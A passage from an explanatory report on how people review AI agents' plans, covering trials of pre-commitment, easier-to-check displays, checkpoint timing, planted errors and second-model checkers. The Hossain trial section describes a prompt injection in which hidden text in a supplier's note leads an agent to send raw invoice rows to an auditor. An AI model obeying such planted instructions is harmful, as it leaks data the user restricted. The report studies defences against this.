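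Experts also did better than novices when sessions ran into trouble, reaching verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of them, meaning the session failed without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Anthropic concludes that experts recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. But "trouble" included failed tests, software errors and repeated attempts as well as signs of a dissatisfied user, so the figures don't separately measure recovery from a misread instruction.

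The comparison is also somewhat circular. The model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A user who spots the agent's mistake will look more expert and will also be more likely to succeed. The relationship may be real, but this measure of expertise probably exaggerates it.

Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This fits the idea that checking a plan's subject matter and checking its code are separate tasks for a reviewer. An accountant, for example, can tell whether a plan applies the right bookkeeping rules without being able to write the program.

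The model classified about 70% of the decisions about what to do as the user's and the rest as the agent's. Each time the agent decides, it could misread what the user wanted. But it isn't always clear who made a decision. When an agent proposes a method and the user accepts it in one sentence, as in the coin-flip trial, either could count as having made the choice.

Success and recovery rates also miss errors that users never notice. A user who asks for recoverable deletion may get an unwanted nightly job that empties the trash, see the tests pass and save the code. That session can count as a verified success unless the transcript reveals the mistake.

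## Trials of changes to the way plans are reviewed

Trials can measure whether a change to the review helps people catch more errors, even though nobody can tell from coding agents' records how many plans based on misread instructions people approve. Researchers and companies have tried getting reviewers to commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's, making the machine's work easier to check, asking for review less often, and having a second model do the checking. Few of these trials used plans based on misread instructions, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

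### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If the person who wanted recoverable deletion writes "deleted bookmarks stay until I remove them myself" before opening the agent's plan, the line about a nightly job that empties the trash will contradict a sentence in front of them. They don't have to recall a wish they may not have formed yet. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and recommend it for agents, partly because it leaves a record others can examine later.

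*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared five ways of showing an AI's suggestions, in a study of 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The other three designs were meant to make people think first. Participants either answered by themselves and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

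When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the three that made them think first. But overall they found the right ingredient about equally often, in 56% and 57% of all cases. One reason is that people who reject a wrong suggestion still have to find the right answer. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the other three, compared with 49% for people with no AI.

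They also seem to have rejected more good suggestions. If every departure from the AI's suggestion counts as a rejection, the catch rate rose from 36% with the ordinary designs to 52% with the others, and the averages imply that the false rejection rate rose from about 28% to 33%. *d′* therefore rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so people probably became slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones as well as more suspicious.

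The three designs that made people think first did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found these designs more complex. They also tended to do worst on wrong AI suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction might well reject the one that helped people catch more errors. The three designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both ingredients correctly 11% of the time, up from 2%. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

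Committing to an answer doesn't make people stick to it. When the agent disagreed, analysts in the coin-flip trial often gave up a preference they had already stated. But those preferences were about which method to use, and an agent can seem to be the expert on methods. It may help plan reviewers more to write down what the result must do than how the agent should do it.

An agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own. If the user has no view, the agent can argue both sides, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest. The experiment by Palod and colleagues gave only weak evidence that this helps. An agent that has confidently misread an instruction may also not realize that there is another side to argue.

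### Making the check cheaper

People may accept a wrong answer because checking it is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Most of them had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

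In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, seeing the AI's route drawn on the maze made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than following a route through it, but in a large maze, checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. Other experiments in the series made the explanation harder to check, for example by writing the route out ("left, up, right, up") instead of drawing it. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check, and also when a correct answer earned more money.

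Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations did not help in earlier experiments. For example, reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. A plan in prose may have the same problem, since working out what twelve steps will do can take nearly as long as designing them.

The maze made checking unusually easy in one respect, because every wrong route had a visible fault. A plan for the wrong job may show no fault until the reader compares it with something else. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a display that makes this comparison easier. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into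 a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The first gave only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the user's restriction at the top and stated the consequence above the buttons: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It linked that sentence to the log entries that supported it and left the judgement to the reviewer.

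| Display | Catch rate | False rejection rate | *d′* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| Instruction and consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, people who saw the consequence approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The two fuller displays took at least twice as long as the short description, and participants found them much more demanding.

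The errors in this trial came from attacks on the agent, not from the agent misunderstanding the user, but the display could help with both. Quoting the user's instruction would fail the test for an informative restatement on its own, because an agent can quote words it has misunderstood. The quotation is useful here because it is shown next to a record of what the agent is about to do, which separate software produces without reading the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a consequence statement even when it is wrong, and recommend testing whether reviewers would notice the error.

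A worked example might take even less effort to check. For the bookmark manager, the agent could write: "You delete a bookmark on 1 March. On 1 April you can no longer restore it." Someone who has never heard of a retention setting can tell immediately whether they want that. The example also passes the test for an informative restatement, since an agent that planned to keep deleted bookmarks forever would have written something else. None of these trials tested such examples, and an agent could easily choose one that doesn't reveal the time limit, such as a bookmark restored after two days.

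Automatic tests are another substitute for prose, and they work best on failures that are hard to overlook. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing statistical scripts. The agent removed almost all failures in which a script didn't run or left out a result, but only about half of those in which the script ran and returned a wrong value. Tests can also miss an error when the agent has misread the request. If it writes a test to confirm that the trash is empty after thirty days, the test will pass even though the principal wanted a different feature. The principal therefore has to supply the expected result, or at least read it.

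### Fewer requests at better moments

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an agent should pause for confirmation during a long task in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first faulty step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. An early error found only at the end therefore means redoing most of the task. But checking every step is tedious, and one participant said they would rather do the work themselves.

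Zhou and colleagues' model compares possible schedules for checking an agent's work and picks the one with the shortest expected total time, including the time people spend looking for errors. For example, suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time. It completes all ten without an error only 35% of the time. With a single check at the end, it has to redo an average of about 4.1 steps, assuming that its repairs work. An extra check after the fifth step cuts this to about 2.6. If each step takes 20 seconds, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of waiting, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

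In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule of checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the model's schedule. It reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Misreading an instruction is usually an early error, made before the agent starts work, so reviewing the plan could save the most time in these cases, provided that the reviewer notices the problem.

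The model assumes that people always identify errors, but in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, participants failed to identify one. Two of these trials involved a hotel that cost slightly more than others but had better transport, and it wasn't clear whether choosing it was a mistake. The model leaves out such cases by assuming a clear line between correct and incorrect results. That assumption often fails when an agent misreads intent, since only the principal can say whether the hotel was what they wanted.

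A rule for when to ask should therefore include the chance that the reviewer will catch the error. A simple version takes the earlier test of whether a prompt is worth reading and applies it to the agent's decision to ask. The agent should ask when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance of an error, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and *k* is the cost of the check. If 2% of plans are wrong, a wrong one costs $500 and a check costs $2 of someone's time, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves an average of $8 per plan. Asking is worthwhile. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as the testers of permission prompts did, saves only $1.36, so the check costs more than it saves. The break-even catch rate in this example is 20%.

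Each of these quantities is easy to get wrong. The cost *k* should include the loss of attention that each request causes for the next one. In the example, each percentage point of catch rate is worth ten cents per plan, so a stream of trivial prompts that lowers the catch rate on plans from 80% to 50% costs $3 per plan, even though no single prompt looks expensive. *k* should also include the cost of false rejections, because the agent has to redo or defend sound work.

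The loss *L* depends on whether anyone can undo the action. If the agent keeps a backup that reduces the loss from $500 to $50, even a perfect reviewer saves only $1 per plan, and the agent should go ahead without asking. Making work reversible can help more than improving the review, at least for errors that someone eventually discovers.

Estimating *p* is hardest for misreadings. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent could start with an estimate of its accuracy and update it after each success or failure. Suppose its starting estimate is equivalent to nine successes and one failure, an error rate of 10%. If it then misreads ten instructions and nobody notices, it counts ten more successes and lowers its estimated error rate to 5%, so it asks less often even though it should ask more.

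### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies plant known errors in an AI agent's output and check whether the reviewer catches them. If a reviewer missed several, the company could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. Airport security uses a similar method. Screeners seldom see a real weapon in a bag, so X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of one into the image and show the screener afterwards whether they caught it.

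The usage records don't show which plans were faulty. If the company planted errors in some plans, it would know which ones were faulty and could calculate the share that reviewers caught. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, as feedback on earlier solutions may have done for the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Measuring one person's catch rate this way would be slow. With 20 planted errors and a true catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Someone who reviews ten plans a week, with an error planted in one of every twenty, would need 40 weeks to see 20 planted errors. A company could get a useful figure for a whole team sooner, but that figure wouldn't show which members had stopped reading.

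Misreadings are also harder to plant than weapons, because the company has to know what the principal wanted to write a plan that departs from it. It could reverse something explicit, such as changing "archive" to "delete", but reviewers might then learn to look for reversed verbs and still miss the gaps in their own instructions. The software must also reliably remove the planted error after a reviewer approves it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees' performance instead of helping them review. People who work alone would have to plant errors for themselves or let the agent do it, which might make them trust its sound plans less.

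### A second model as critic or gatekeeper

A second model can comment on a plan before the principal reads it, or it can approve actions in the principal's place. As a critic, it might point out that "old customer records" has several meanings and that the agent has chosen one, which the principal could have missed. But the comments also give the principal more to read, and if the critic finds nothing, the principal may stop looking, as Skitka's students did when their automated aid was silent.

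The critic may also accept false claims too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to audit along with notes from another program, some of which were false. The models challenged false alarms much more often than false assurances that a safety check was present. A plan contains many assurances, such as "users will still be able to restore deleted items", and a critic that accepts them without checking will miss the same errors as a hurried reader. When the notes contained false assurances, checking each claim against the code in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

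Most approval requests go away when a second model checks the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, if that model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make this kind of check the default in most of its Claude apps for three of its subscription plans.

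Automated checks miss cases too, and they can stop legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software by letting it block actions by two agents. The agents took far fewer forbidden actions, but they also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 206 out of 240 instead of 214. The software blocked many more legitimate tasks when part of the record was missing, because it was designed to stop an agent when evidence was missing.

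### Helping the reviewer or replacing them

If a reviewer catches too few errors to justify asking for approval, a designer can help them catch more or stop asking. Mitchell and colleagues argue for helping the reviewer. They say developers should redesign agents around what people need to exercise judgement, and organisations that use agents should protect people's skills. Anthropic has instead moved routine approvals to an automated check.

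In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more work a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues build on this idea to argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. They therefore recommend regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and an end to productivity targets that discourage careful review. They add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, tired reviewers will reward plans that are easy to skim, and later plans will be even easier to approve without thought.

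They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they point out, whereas an agent asks the user to keep track of a plan with many steps and authorise actions along the way. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but reply that no screen design can fully make up for fatigue from long sessions or for giving the review to someone without the right skills.

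Their case is stronger for the reviewer's task of foreseeing what a plan will do than for the task of knowing what you want. Foreseeing what a plan will do is a skill that someone who stops writing software could plausibly lose. Knowing what you want is less likely to fade for lack of practice, although you may never work out the details if an agent always does so first. They also recommend that the person who approves the work not be someone who benefits from it. This would remove a motive to approve it without scrutiny, but it could make misreadings harder to catch. The principal usually benefits and so would be excluded, and an independent reviewer knows less about what the principal meant.

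Most of their proposals are also untested on agents' plans and draw on research in other settings. They describe some of the evidence that AI use weakens thinking as preliminary, and note that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach by requiring providers of systems it classes as high-risk to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This duty was originally due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since telling people to check did not help in Skitka's experiments.

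Anthropic bases its argument mainly on how far its automated check outperformed the testers on planted commands. The company also reports that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have adopted it first. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The rule for when to ask supports that advice even if people review badly. If the possible loss in the earlier example is $50,000 instead of $500, a $2 check with a catch rate of 13.6% saves $136 per plan.

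Although the two sides reach different conclusions, Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and limits within which an agent can act without asking. The two sides differ mainly over how people would use the attention this frees up. People who no longer answer dozens of prompts might read plans more carefully, or they might become less involved in the work and understand the plans less. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to manual approval or an automated check and planting a few plans based on misread requests in both groups.

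### Can an automated check know what the principal meant?

Replacing the reviewer with software works only if the software has the knowledge the reviewer would have used, which it does for many dangerous actions. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the mismatch because it could compare the action with the words "read-only" in the request.

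In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, software that could compare an agent's actions with the user's stated restriction detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps. Without that comparison, it detected 37.5% and raised more false alarms. The software would do little to help a user who never thought to write a restriction such as "summary totals only".

Software can learn some of a person's unstated preferences from their past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an AI assistant share in various situations, then trained a model to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time, but only 66.9% of the time when it had no record of the person's earlier decisions. Restricting the model to confident predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4% but left many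 decisions unmade.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. If Wu and colleagues calculated their precision (92.8%) and recall (85.2%) in the usual way, about 70% of the answers were of the same kind. A program that always gave the most common answer would then have done at least as well as the model did without a history. The predictions were useful only when the model had a history, and even one to four earlier requests improved them by 10.8%.

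Data sharing is a favourable case for this method because the same kinds of decision recur and people's answers were fairly consistent. Someone who asks for a new feature may have no relevant history. Past choices can also be misleading. If a manager has archived old records five times but wants to delete them the sixth time because a customer has asked her to, a model that has learned her habits would confidently predict that she wants to archive them.

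Another limitation of a second model that reads the same instruction as the agent is that it may make the same mistake. Suppose an instruction has two readings and the agent picks the wrong one. A checker that interprets the instruction independently and picks the right reading three times in four will disagree with the agent that often, and can raise the alarm. But a copy of the same model may make the same guess nearly every time, as the agent in the coin-flip trial did when it had no assigned preferences. Agreement between two copies would then be weak evidence of what the principal wanted.

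Even so, a checker can notice that there are two readings without knowing which is right. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases their software can't resolve, along with a statement of what is missing. For the customer records, the software could ask "Archive these or delete them permanently?" and the manager could answer in a few seconds. She wouldn't have to search a page of fluent text for the agent's guess, because the agent wouldn't have guessed yet.
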